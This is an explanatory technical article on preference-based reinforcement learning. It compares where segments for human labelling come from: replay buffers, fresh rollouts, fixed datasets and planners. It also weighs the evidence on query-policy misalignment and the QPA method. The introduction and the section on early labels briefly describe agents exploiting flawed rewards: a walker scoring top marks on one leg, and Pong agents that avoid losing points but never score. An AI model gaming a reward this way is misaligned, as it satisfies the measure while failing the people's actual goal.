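# Choosing trajectory segments for human preference labelling: replay buffer versus fresh rollouts

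## How human comparisons train an agent

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, from people's judgements about which of two pieces of its behaviour is better. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, and its policy, today usually a neural network, determines the action it takes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every action also brings a reward, a number that a designer has programmed in advance. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as finding the policy that maximises the expected sum of those rewards.

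Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Anyone can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but it is hard to turn that judgement into a formula over a robot's sensor readings. Formulas that look sensible can also reward the wrong behaviour. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker on a standard benchmark's hand-written reward, and it got top scores while walking on one leg. An agent they trained on 200 human comparisons instead used both legs. People can sometimes demonstrate the behaviour they want, but few can do so for a body with many joints and a non-human shape.

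Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the method to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. The better-known name, reinforcement learning from human feedback, came later, and many researchers now also use it for learning from corrections, ratings and advice in natural language. Christiano and colleagues made the method work with deep neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots, and later work has largely kept the structure of their training loop.

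### Once round the loop

The loop starts when the policy acts in its environment, producing trajectories, which are records of the agent's states and actions. A program cuts short segments of consecutive states and actions from these trajectories and puts two segments side by side as video clips. Each pair is called a query, and the person who answers it is the labeller.

In the 2017 experiments, the clips lasted one to two seconds. The labellers were mostly contractors working from a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They could choose either clip, declare a tie, or answer that they couldn't tell. If they couldn't tell, the program discarded the query. Every other answer became a label in the labelled set, which holds all labels so far and the segments they refer to.

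The program then fits the reward model to the labelled set. The reward model is a second neural network that predicts a reward from a state and an action. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise this predicted reward. As the agent's behaviour changes, it produces new trajectories, and the program cuts new segments from them. Christiano and colleagues ran acting, labelling and fitting at the same time, so the agent never had to wait for a person.

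A deep agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score. The reward model scores every step instead, so the people in the 2017 study needed to judge less than 1% of them.

### From choices to rewards

A labeller gives a choice, and the policy needs a number at every step. The bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In the form that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, every item has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers one item to another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. For segments, the strength is the exponential of the total predicted reward:

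$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the segments, $\hat r$ is the reward model, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. In much the same way, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities agree with the labels as well as possible. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, which sums over every query in the labelled set $\mathcal D$:

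$$L = -\sum_{\mathcal D} \left[ \mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \right]$$

The label $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is (1, 0) if the person chose the first segment, (0, 1) if they chose the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

Take two segments of three steps each, with these predicted rewards:

| Segment | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
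| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The probability that the labeller prefers A is $e^{1.5} / (e^{1.5} + e^{0.5})$, or about 0.73. If the labeller chooses A, the query adds $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss. If the labeller chooses B, it adds $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and training lowers the predicted rewards in A and raises those in B. The size of the update is proportional to the error in the probability, so the unexpected answer changes the model about 2.7 times as much as the expected one.

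That push is also the same at all three steps. A label contains no information about which moment in the clip determined the preference, so the reward model can only separate good moments from bad ones after many comparisons in which they appear alongside different moments. A label also doesn't fix the absolute level of the rewards. Adding 10 to every predicted reward in the table would leave the probability at 0.73, because the segments are equally long.

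The reward model learns only about the states and actions that appear in the clips, and about others that the network treats as similar. Everywhere else its output is close to a guess, but the agent still trains on it, so it matters which clips people see.

Labellers sometimes make mistakes, even on obvious pairs, so Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula to assume that a person answers at random one time in ten. In the example, this only lowers the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.71, but it keeps the probability of either answer from falling below 5%, which limits how much a single mistaken label can distort the fit.

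In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues raise a deeper objection. They doubt that people judge a clip by adding up the reward inside it. They imagine one clip that ends as a car speeds towards a brick wall, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total reward because the crash penalty falls after the clip ends, but most viewers would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose regret instead, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. In a grid-world task, regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. Instructions may affect which measure people use. The 2017 contractors were told to judge only what they saw in the clip, which favours summed reward. Despite its flaws, summed reward remains the usual model in this field.

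### Why old behaviour piles up

Reinforcement-learning algorithms differ in which data they can learn from. An on-policy algorithm learns only from the current policy's actions. It stores a fixed number of steps in what *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) calls a rollout buffer, updates the policy, and then needs new data because the stored steps came from the old policy. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from the actions of other policies, including earlier versions of the current one. It stores steps in a replay buffer, which *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes as a first-in, first-out queue of fixed size. Once the queue is full, each new step replaces the oldest, and training samples steps at random from the whole queue.

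A replay buffer lets the agent learn from the same step many times, but many of the steps it holds are old. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) explain in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* that the usual buffer for Atari agents holds one million steps, and that the agent updates its network once every four steps. The oldest step in a full buffer therefore comes from a policy 250,000 updates back, and the buffer also holds steps from every version since. An on-policy agent doesn't accumulate old steps, because it discards its data after each round of learning. Fedus and colleagues note that a step's age is only a rough guide to how much it differs from current behaviour, since a policy that cycles through a few habits will leave old steps that look just like new ones.

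The visitation distribution, which is how often a policy reaches each state and action, describes the difference more exactly. A robot learning to walk spends most of its time on the floor under an early policy, but is mostly upright and mid-stride, and rarely on the floor, under a later one. The replay buffer mixes the distributions of all the policies that filled it, and the mixture may be quite unlike the robot's current behaviour.

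Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms because they wanted a learner that could cope with a reward model that kept changing as labels arrived. An off-policy agent's replay buffer stores each step with a reward from the version of the reward model used at the time, so each refit leaves the stored rewards out of date. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues solved this problem by recomputing the reward of every stored step after every refit. On three simulated walking and running tasks, their agent needed 1,400 labels to perform as well as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. An on-policy rival did not match its own algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels.

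PEBBLE also lets the agent explore before the first query, so the replay buffer does not explain the whole gap. But Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave both agents the same exploration phase and query-selection rule in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for such methods, and the off-policy agent still performed better in most environments.

Most recent methods have followed PEBBLE, and they usually draw their queries from the replay buffer too. Recomputing rewards corrects the values stored in the buffer, but the recorded behaviour stays the same. The labeller may therefore watch behaviour that the agent gave up long ago. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) named this mismatch in the title of their paper, *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

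### What a label costs

In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer the average query. Each simulated robot task used 700 human labels and each Atari game used 5,500, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of a person's time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day of computing.

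These figures date from the method's introduction and are not a standard for today. Christiano and colleagues needed 900 queries to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips; four years later, Lee and colleagues needed 50. Budgets in the hundreds are still normal, however, and individual answers have not obviously become quicker. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) reports an average of 7.1 seconds per comparison of car-racing clips, with wide variation, so 500 queries took about an hour. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people each compared 50 pairs for each of two robot-arm tasks, giving 500 labels per task.

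Because people are slow, researchers often replace them with a scripted teacher, a program that adds up a benchmark task's true reward over each segment and instantly picks the one with the higher total. The agent never receives this reward, but researchers can use it afterwards to score the agent. In the 2017 robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where human labels worked better.

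Scripted teachers, however, give cleaner labels than people do. For *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues built scripted teachers that answer 10% of comparisons wrongly, give more weight to the end of a segment, or skip pairs in which neither segment shows anything worthwhile. They found that wrong labels often hurt the leading algorithms badly. *Preference Transformer* (2023) compared scripted answers with those of real people and found high rates of disagreement on every task it tested. In a maze, for example, people took account of which way the agent was heading, which was not part of the script. Results from a scripted teacher are therefore good evidence of how an algorithm uses clean labels but weaker evidence of how it will perform with human labels.

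### The choice of clips

When people can label only a few hundred pairs of clips and the agent has stored perhaps a million steps, the program needs a rule for choosing which pairs to show. The simplest is to draw pairs at random. A common alternative is to choose pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the labelled set, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept those on which the three predictions varied most. If the models put the probability that a person prefers the first clip at 0.95, 0.50 and 0.15, the existing labels leave the preference uncertain, and a new label should be informative. If they predict 0.72, 0.73 and 0.75, a new label will probably change the models little.

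This rule measures how uncertain the reward models' predictions are for a segment, but not whether the agent's current policy will ever lead it back to that situation.

Suppose the walking robot has just managed its first few steps and the labeller has time for one more query. The program could show two clips of the robot falling over last week, or two from a fresh rollout, a trajectory that the current policy has just produced. If the clips are the same length, judging either pair takes about the same few seconds, since Christiano and colleagues found that judging time grew roughly in line with clip length for all but the shortest clips. The choice therefore depends on which label would improve the agent more. A label on the fresh pair helps the reward model compare the strides the robot is choosing between now, while a label on the old pair covers behaviour that the robot has abandoned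 but could return to if the reward model came to overrate it.

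## Where candidate segments come from and what each source costs

A program cuts each pair of segments from a set of trajectories called the candidate pool. These trajectories can come from the current policy, the agent's past experience, someone else's recordings, or a learned model of the environment. The sources differ mainly in the behaviour they can show and how many environment steps they need.

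| Source | Extra environment steps | Behaviour it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Special rollouts | Every step of the rollouts | What the current policy does |
| Latest training trajectories | None | What the current policy does, or one slightly older |
| Replay buffer | None | Anything the agent has done that is still in store |
| Fixed dataset | None after the recording | Whatever the recording contains |
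| Training steered by a planner | None, but far more computing | Behaviour with high predicted reward or high uncertainty |
| Synthesised trajectories | Only those that train the dynamics model | Anything the model can simulate |

### Special rollouts for the labeller

The surest way to get segments of current behaviour is to pause training, run the current policy for a few episodes (attempts at the task, each from a reset to the end), and cut segments from the result. This also lets the programmer control the conditions. For example, agents usually add some randomness to their actions during training so that they keep exploring, and a special rollout can leave it out.

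If the simulator can return to a chosen state, both clips in a query can start from the same point, so the labeller compares only what the agent did next. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's 2012 method relied on such resets. Christiano and colleagues did not use them, because in a task with dozens of joints, the robot could never reach most randomly chosen states. Their clips mostly begin in different situations, which they acknowledge makes people's answers harder to interpret.

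Hu and colleagues considered collecting fresh rollouts for labelling with their off-policy agent, but decided against it because of the extra steps. Their labelling schedule gives a rough estimate of how many steps this would take. On tasks with a four-legged robot, they put 100 queries to a scripted teacher in each session, and each query has two segments of 50 steps. If no step appears twice, a session uses 10,000 steps, or ten episodes of 1,000 steps. Ten sessions would therefore add 100,000 steps to the roughly 300,000 that the agent takes in the same period anyway. With a two-legged walker, they asked only ten queries per session. Those would fit into a single episode, but then all 20 segments would come from that episode.

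Whether collecting 100,000 steps is a significant burden depends on the environment. A simulator that runs 1,000 steps a second takes less than two minutes, whereas people need about an hour to answer 1,000 queries at 3 to 5 seconds each, the rate of Christiano's contractors. A physical robot that takes ten actions a second needs almost three hours to collect the steps. Someone also has to return it to its starting position 100 times, and each attempt wears the hardware and risks a fall.

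An off-policy agent can still learn from the rollouts collected for labelling by adding them to its replay buffer, so those steps needn't be lost to training. The remaining drawback is that the policy isn't updated during the collection. If it were, the rollouts would be ordinary training trajectories, and the programmer might as well use those.

### Trajectories that training has just produced

An on-policy agent doesn't need special rollouts for labelling, because everything it collects comes from the current policy. Christiano and colleagues designed their pipeline around this and cut their segments from the trajectories that training had just produced, so the clips required no environment steps beyond those the agent needed for learning.

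The policy keeps training while a query is in the queue, so a clip is slightly out of date by the time the labeller answers. Lack of variety is a more serious limit. If the policy has settled into one behaviour, both clips will show it, and the labeller will have little to choose between. The on-policy agent that Lee and colleagues tested in *B-Pref* has the same limit.

The open-source Python library imitation, which implements several reward-learning methods, also uses recent training trajectories. In its *preference comparisons* module, a wrapper around the environment records every trajectory the agent completes in training. For labelling, the program takes the newest trajectories until it has the required number of steps and discards the rest. If training has produced too few steps, it runs the current policy again to make up the difference. It raises an error if the next round of training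 starts before the recorder is empty, so the pool never includes trajectories from earlier rounds.

A programmer can also have the library take a chosen fraction of the steps from extra rollouts in which control switches at random between the current policy and one that picks random actions. The fraction is zero by default, but a worked example in imitation's documentation, *Preference Comparisons*, sets it to 5%. These rollouts use environment steps that the agent doesn't train on, but they can show the labeller mistakes that the policy no longer makes by itself.

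Whatever the source, the way a program cuts segments also affects what labellers see. Programs usually pick each starting point at random, which makes steps near the beginning and end of an episode less likely to appear, according to a comment in the code of the imitation library. A 1,000-step episode contains 951 possible 50-step segments. A step in the middle belongs to 50 of them, while the last step belongs to one. Trajectories shorter than a segment never appear. If an episode ends when the robot falls over, labellers will seldom see the moment of the fall, and they will never see falls that happen before the episode is one segment long.

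### The replay buffer and the three stores in B-Pref

PEBBLE and two of its 2022 successors, SURF and RUNE, draw their queries from stored experience. Reusing this experience requires no extra environment steps and gives the widest choice of any source that relies on the agent's own behaviour, since the pool can include segments from before the first label.

The earliest segments in that pool are partly deliberate. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, and people learn little from comparing two clips of random movement. PEBBLE therefore begins with an exploration phase, in which the agent earns a bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The bonus is the logarithm of the distance from the new state to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the earlier ones. *B-Pref* runs this phase for 10,000 steps, about as long as ten special rollouts, and draws all of the first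 queries from it.

In the original PEBBLE experiments, Lee and colleagues tested the exploration phase on a four-legged walking task with 1,400 labels. The agent learned faster and ended up walking better with it, which they attribute to more diverse clips. Some of the gain may be unrelated to the labels, though, because an agent that has explored also starts training with a more capable policy.

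Much of the later work on off-policy methods uses the public code for B-Pref. According to Hu and colleagues, this code has three separate stores:

- The replay buffer holds the states, actions and predicted rewards from which the agent learns.
- The query selection buffer holds a copy of the trajectories without the predicted rewards. The program cuts segments for the labeller from this copy only.
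- The labelled set, which they call the preference buffer, holds the answered queries.

Because the first two are separate, a programmer can change what the labeller sees without changing what the agent learns from. Hu and colleagues do this in their method, QPA. They shrink the query selection buffer to a recent window, a candidate pool that contains only the last $N$ trajectories, and set $N$ to 10 on most tasks.

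The usual size of the query selection buffer is less clear. Lee and colleagues write that all of the agent's experience goes into it, but Hu and colleagues list its size as 100 in their settings for PEBBLE, which also apply to their SURF baseline. They give no unit, but they describe a first-in, first-out buffer of trajectories, so the figure almost certainly means 100 trajectories. The limit is easy to miss because the table of settings in the *B-Pref* paper doesn't include it, and the run commands in the B-Pref code's README let a user choose the teacher, the label budget and the query selection rule, but not the size of this buffer.

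With 1,000-step episodes, 100 trajectories span 100,000 steps and ten span 10,000. How much of the agent's history the larger pool covers depends on how long labelling goes on. Hu and colleagues' schedules give these figures:

| Simulated robot | Labels per session | Steps between sessions | Steps by the last session | Share of history in 100 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, Cheetah (two legs) | 10 | 20,000 | about 200,000 | half |
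| Quadruped (four legs) | 100 | 30,000 | about 300,000 | a third |
| Humanoid | 50 | 5,000 | about 1,000,000 | a tenth |

Up to step 100,000, the baseline draws on everything the agent has done. After that, the oldest trajectories drop out, beginning with those from the exploration phase, which are all gone by about step 110,000.

The size of the pool strongly affects how recent the sampled segments are. At the walker's last session, the agent has taken 20,000 steps since the session before. If the program picks at random from the whole history, a segment has a 10% chance of coming from those steps, and there is a 1% chance that both segments of a query do. With a pool of 100 trajectories, the chances are 20% and 4%. With a pool of ten, every segment comes from those steps.

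When Hu and colleagues report that QPA does better than PEBBLE, they are therefore comparing a window of ten trajectories with one of 100. On the humanoid task, nine tenths of the agent's history had left the baseline's pool by the last session, so their results can't show how a pool that kept everything would have done. It would have done worse than the published baseline if old segments waste labels, but could have done better if they help the reward model stay accurate on behaviour that might return. In the first case, the advantage of recent segments over a full replay buffer is larger than the reported one. The same doubt applies to any other study that runs this code with a pool of 100 and describes the baseline as sampling from the replay buffer. Anyone who repeats such a comparison should report the size of the pool in steps, and preferably include a run with no limit.

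### Recordings from before training

In offline preference-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of trajectories, recorded earlier without rewards, instead of acting in the environment. New queries require no environment steps, which suits tasks where trial and error is dangerous or slow. People can also label clips without waiting for a training run to produce new ones.

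The difficulty is to choose well from what is there. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, argue that the usual rule, ensemble disagreement, can spend labels on parts of the dataset that have no bearing on the best policy. Their alternative compares value functions, which estimate the total reward that will follow from a given point. They train several reward models on resamples of the labels, train a value function on each, and pick the pair of trajectories that maximises

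$$\left| \left(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\right) - \left(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\right) \right|$$

where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are two of the value functions and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the trajectories. Suppose the two functions give these values:

| Trajectory | $V_i$ | $V_j$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 2 |

$V_i$ and $V_j$ differ by 5 on both A and C. Both rate A higher than C by 2, so the pair A and C scores 0, and a label would not help to decide between the functions. The pair A and B scores 8, because $V_i$ rates A higher by 6 and $V_j$ rates B higher by 2, so either answer from the person will count against one of the functions.

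Yang and colleagues got good results with as few as ten queries per task on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Their method needs fewer labels but more computing, because the program updates the reward models and value functions after every answer. A labeller who works through the queries in one sitting has to wait for each update.

A fixed dataset also limits what a reward model can learn from labels. If no recording shows an open drawer, labellers can't indicate that an open drawer is good. The policy may also learn behaviour that the recordings don't contain, where the reward model has no data to draw on. Yang and colleagues limit the damage by giving less weight to future rewards wherever their value functions disagree most. An online agent could address the problem by acting in the environment and sending the new clips to a labeller, but an offline agent can't collect fresh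 rollouts.

### Planned and imagined behaviour

A program can change the agent's behaviour to produce more useful clips, instead of choosing among existing ones. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2026) use a population of agents for this in *PB²*, because they think existing methods explore too little and often settle too early on inferior policies. Several policies can give the labeller more contrasting behaviour at any one time than a single policy can, but each needs its own environment steps.

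*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single agent and gives it a planner. The planner uses a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Before each real action, the planner simulates 512 action sequences of seven or eleven steps, keeps the best 64 and generates new sequences around them, for six rounds in all. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward, plus a bonus if ensembles of models disagree about its rewards, future states or long-term value. The agent then carries out only the first action of the winning sequence and plans again.

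The labeller sees only ten-step segments of what the agent actually did, never these imagined trajectories. The program searches the whole replay buffer for segments, so the planner affects the labels only through the behaviour that ends up in the buffer. Planning adds no environment steps, but the program has to compute more than 20,000 imagined steps for every real one. When the labels run out, the planner stops and the learned policy takes over.

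Nabail and colleagues tested the method on ten Meta-World tasks, with a scripted teacher and between 500 and 10,000 labels per task. Averaged over the first million steps of training, the agent succeeded 76.1% of the time, compared with 60.8% for RUNE, which has no dynamics model. The success rate was 69.3% without the special rule for choosing pairs, and 62.6% without either that rule or the uncertainty bonuses, so about half of the gain came from the way the agent behaved. It's hard to say how much of that half is due to better clips, because an agent that explores well also finds successful behaviour sooner.

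*UBP2* requires the agent to act before a person can judge its behaviour, but *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) does not. Its method, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), searches a learned dynamics model for a trajectory that would be informative to label, and a person then judges behaviour that never took place. People can therefore explain that a robot shouldn't fall down the stairs without any robot having to fall. The queries require no environment steps, although the dynamics model needs some experience to learn from.

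The quality of synthesised clips depends on the dynamics model, which may produce movements that the real robot could never make. The current policy also might not follow an informative trajectory, so a synthetic segment can lie as far outside the policy's visitation distribution as a very old one. Running the current policy inside the dynamics model would avoid this mismatch and produce something close to fresh rollouts without new environment steps, but the labeller would be judging the model's errors along with the policy's behaviour.

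## Whether labels on old behaviour are wasted

Old segments require no new environment steps, but labelling them still uses up labels. The argument for fresh segments is that a label improves the agent most when it concerns behaviour the current policy still produces.

### Collecting every label at the start

The best-known evidence for this view is an experiment in which Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the beginning of training, and so only on early behaviour. A scripted teacher gave the usual number of labels, 700 per robot task or 5,000 per Atari game. Their normal schedule spreads queries over the whole run, although a quarter of the robot-task labels are for behaviour from an untrained policy.

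The resulting agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same events. Christiano and colleagues explain that the visitation distribution shifts during training, so a reward model fitted to early clips captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player presumably misses most balls and hardly ever wins a point, so the early clips would show many points being lost and almost none being won.

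This is good evidence that labelling has to continue during training, but much weaker evidence against showing people old segments later on, because the experiment changed both when the labels arrived and which behaviour they covered. A program that samples from the whole replay buffer late in training still shows people some late behaviour, but less of it. If a new behaviour appeared in the last tenth of the agent's experience, and the program picks both segments in each query at random, about 19% of queries will include at least one segment from that period. Finding out whether the other 81% are wasted requires an experiment that keeps the timing of the labels fixed and changes only the source of the segments.

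### Query-policy misalignment

Hu and colleagues start from the observation that elaborate rules for choosing informative queries, such as ensemble disagreement, often did little better than random choice in earlier work. They blame query-policy misalignment, the selection of queries that lie outside the current policy's visitation distribution. Labelling such a query may improve the reward model, but for behaviour the agent no longer produces. Choosing by disagreement could make this worse, since reward models tend to disagree about behaviour that has few labels, including movements the agent tried once and dropped.

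Their first demonstration is a small navigation task. An agent starts at (1, 1) on a flat square, has to reach (10, 10), and can change each coordinate by up to 1 per step, so the shortest route takes nine steps. The true reward is minus the distance to the goal. Hu and colleagues trained PEBBLE with three rules for selecting segments: at random from stored experience, by ensemble disagreement, or from the most recent experience. A scripted teacher answered only eight queries, one at a time, about five-step segments. The first query was random under all three rules.

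They then plotted the second to fifth queries on a map of where the current policy was going. Selecting segments at random or by disagreement mostly picked ones from elsewhere, and the agent whose labels covered recent segments learned much faster. Its learned reward also penalised detours more strictly than the true reward, which was a useful difference.

For three harder tasks, in which simulated robots walk or run, they measured the mismatch by computing the log-likelihood of the queried segments under the current policy. The log-likelihood is high if the policy would probably take the same actions in the same states. Suppose the policy's actions in some state average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. An old action of −0.3 then has a log-likelihood 8 lower than an action of 0.5, so it is about 3,000 times less likely. PEBBLE's queries had low log-likelihoods throughout training, and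 recent segments had much higher ones.

Log-likelihood covers only part of what misalignment means, however. The full probability that a policy $\pi$ produces a segment has three parts:

$$\log P(\sigma) = \log d^\pi(s_1) + \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_t \log T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $d^\pi(s_1)$ is how often the policy reaches the segment's first state, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of each action, and $T$ is the probability that the environment moves to the next state. $T$ doesn't depend on the policy, and the log-likelihood of the actions includes only the $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ terms, so it leaves out how often the policy reaches the first state. A clip of a robot getting up from the floor could therefore score well if the current policy would get up the same way, even if that policy never falls.

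Recent segments score higher, which is also unsurprising because a policy nearly identical to the current one produced them. The measurement confirms that PEBBLE's queries show outdated behaviour, but whether labels on that behaviour are wasted depends on how well the agent learns.

In their most direct test, on the same three tasks, Hu and colleagues added their selection rule to PEBBLE and changed nothing else. The resulting agents performed considerably better with the same number of labels. Adding the rule to MRN, a 2022 method that adjusts the reward model according to the performance of the agent's value function, also helped.

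These tests are the strongest evidence for fresh segments, because the agent's own training stays the same. QPA, the full method, picks segments at random from a recent window, whereas PEBBLE picks them by disagreement from a larger pool. It is unclear whether the PEBBLE test also replaced disagreement with random choice. If it did, part of the gain may have come from that change. All three tasks also reward a steady gait. Once a robot can run, its current behaviour includes nearly everything a labeller needs to judge, which is less true of a task with distinct stages.

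Driss and colleagues ran a similar test with their population of agents, again on simulated locomotion. Their complete method, which uses recent segments, did best overall, but a version not restricted to recent segments was competitive in some environments. Heo et al. (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, accept Hu and colleagues' diagnosis and include a segment's likelihood under the policy in their selection rule.

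### How the complete method scores

QPA's published results are more impressive than the isolated tests, but harder to interpret. The table shows a selection, with the mean and standard deviation over five training runs. The first six rows are scores out of 1,000, and the last two are success rates. The last column is for an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
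|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 60 | 205 ± 103 | 544 ± 105 | 672 ± 129 | 949 ± 22 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Walker-walk | 150 | 571 ± 168 | 830 ± 38 | 862 ± 128 | 949 ± 22 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 ± 20 |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 503 ± 86 |
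| Door-unlock | 2,000 | 74% ± 38 | 51% ± 38 | 80% ± 38 | 100% ± 0 |
| Door-open | 3,000 | 80% ± 40 | 50% ± 42 | 84% ± 15 | 100% ± 0 |

QPA has the highest mean of the three preference-based methods in every row. On Walker-walk it did better with 60 labels than PEBBLE did with 150. Its lead over PEBBLE there shrinks from 467 points to 292 as the number of labels increases, so careful selection seems to matter most when labels are scarce.

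With only five runs, some of the other gaps could easily be chance. On Door-unlock, the averages for QPA and PEBBLE are only six points apart, and a standard deviation of 38 points gives each average a standard error of about 17. On Quadruped-walk, the gap of 179 is slightly smaller than its standard error of about 190. The gap between QPA and PEBBLE on Walker-walk with 100 labels is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance.

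Even a reliable gap in this table couldn't be attributed to segment selection alone, because QPA also trains the agent more often on recent experience and cuts 20 pairs of shorter snippets from each labelled query to give the reward model more examples. Hu and colleagues added these components to PEBBLE one at a time. Selecting recent segments helped, but the full result also required training the agent more often on recent experience, which on its own slightly improved results on some tasks. The extra snippets helped on most tasks but not all.

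In a small test with human labellers, two members of the research team also gave 100 labels on Cheetah-run, and QPA again learned more from them than PEBBLE did. The labellers could skip pairs they found hard to judge, and these didn't count towards the 100. If recent segments look more alike, people may skip more of them, and a count of answered queries would then understate the time labelling took. The test is weak evidence because it covered one task and used two labellers who presumably knew its purpose, but it is the only result here that does not depend on a scripted teacher.

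Comparisons by other groups are less favourable. Driss and colleagues used almost the same navigation task as Hu and colleagues, with a start at (0, 0) and clips of 50 steps instead of five. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Labels | PEBBLE | QPA |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −324 ± 66 | −406 ± 165 |
| 6 | −156 ± 41 | −285 ± 160 |
| 8 | −196 ± 96 | −235 ± 155 |
| 10 | −165 ± 71 | −112 ± 24 |

With 8 labels, the number in Hu and colleagues' example, QPA has the lower average. In a maze task, QPA was behind with 8 and 12 labels and ahead with 16 and 20. Results vary too much between runs to draw conclusions from any single result, but Driss and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the pattern. They argue that a single agent's recent segments resemble one another, and that each uninformative comparison is a serious loss when there are only a handful of labels.

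In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared QPA and PEBBLE on six robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, also with five runs each. After a million steps, both methods succeeded 53% of the time on average, but the results varied widely by task. QPA did much better at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) and much worse at closing a window (26% against 60%). At unlocking a door, where Hu and colleagues had found QPA slightly ahead, it succeeded 28% of the time and PEBBLE 52%. These tests again used the complete method, so the changed replay could be responsible for the poor results as well as the good ones. Still, the results suggest that QPA's large gains on walking and running don't carry over reliably to object-manipulation tasks.

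### An error bound for the current policy

Hu and colleagues support their argument with a short piece of mathematics, which they offer as an intuition rather than a tight guarantee. It limits how wrong the agent's value estimates can be:

$$\left\| Q_r^\pi - \hat Q_{\hat r}^\pi \right\|_{d^\pi} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $Q_r^\pi$ is the true value of an action in a state: the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy $\pi$.
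- $\hat Q_{\hat r}^\pi$ is the agent's estimate of that value, learned from the reward model $\hat r$ instead of the true reward $r$.
- $d^\pi$ is the policy's visitation distribution. The bars with this subscript stand for the average size of the error over the states and actions that the policy visits.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1. A reward $k$ steps in the future counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as one now.
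- $\epsilon$ is the largest average error allowed in the reward model, over the same states and actions.
- $\alpha$ is the largest average error that the agent adds when it estimates values from the reward model.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the limit is $0.02/0.01 + 0.5 = 2.5$. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, values can be as high as 100, so an average error of 2.5 is modest. But dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies the reward error by 100. Errors in places the policy never visits don't count, which is why the advice is to label segments from the places it does visit.

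The bound holds because the value error at one step is at most the reward error there plus $\gamma$ times the value error at the next step. Applying this repeatedly limits the value error to $\epsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

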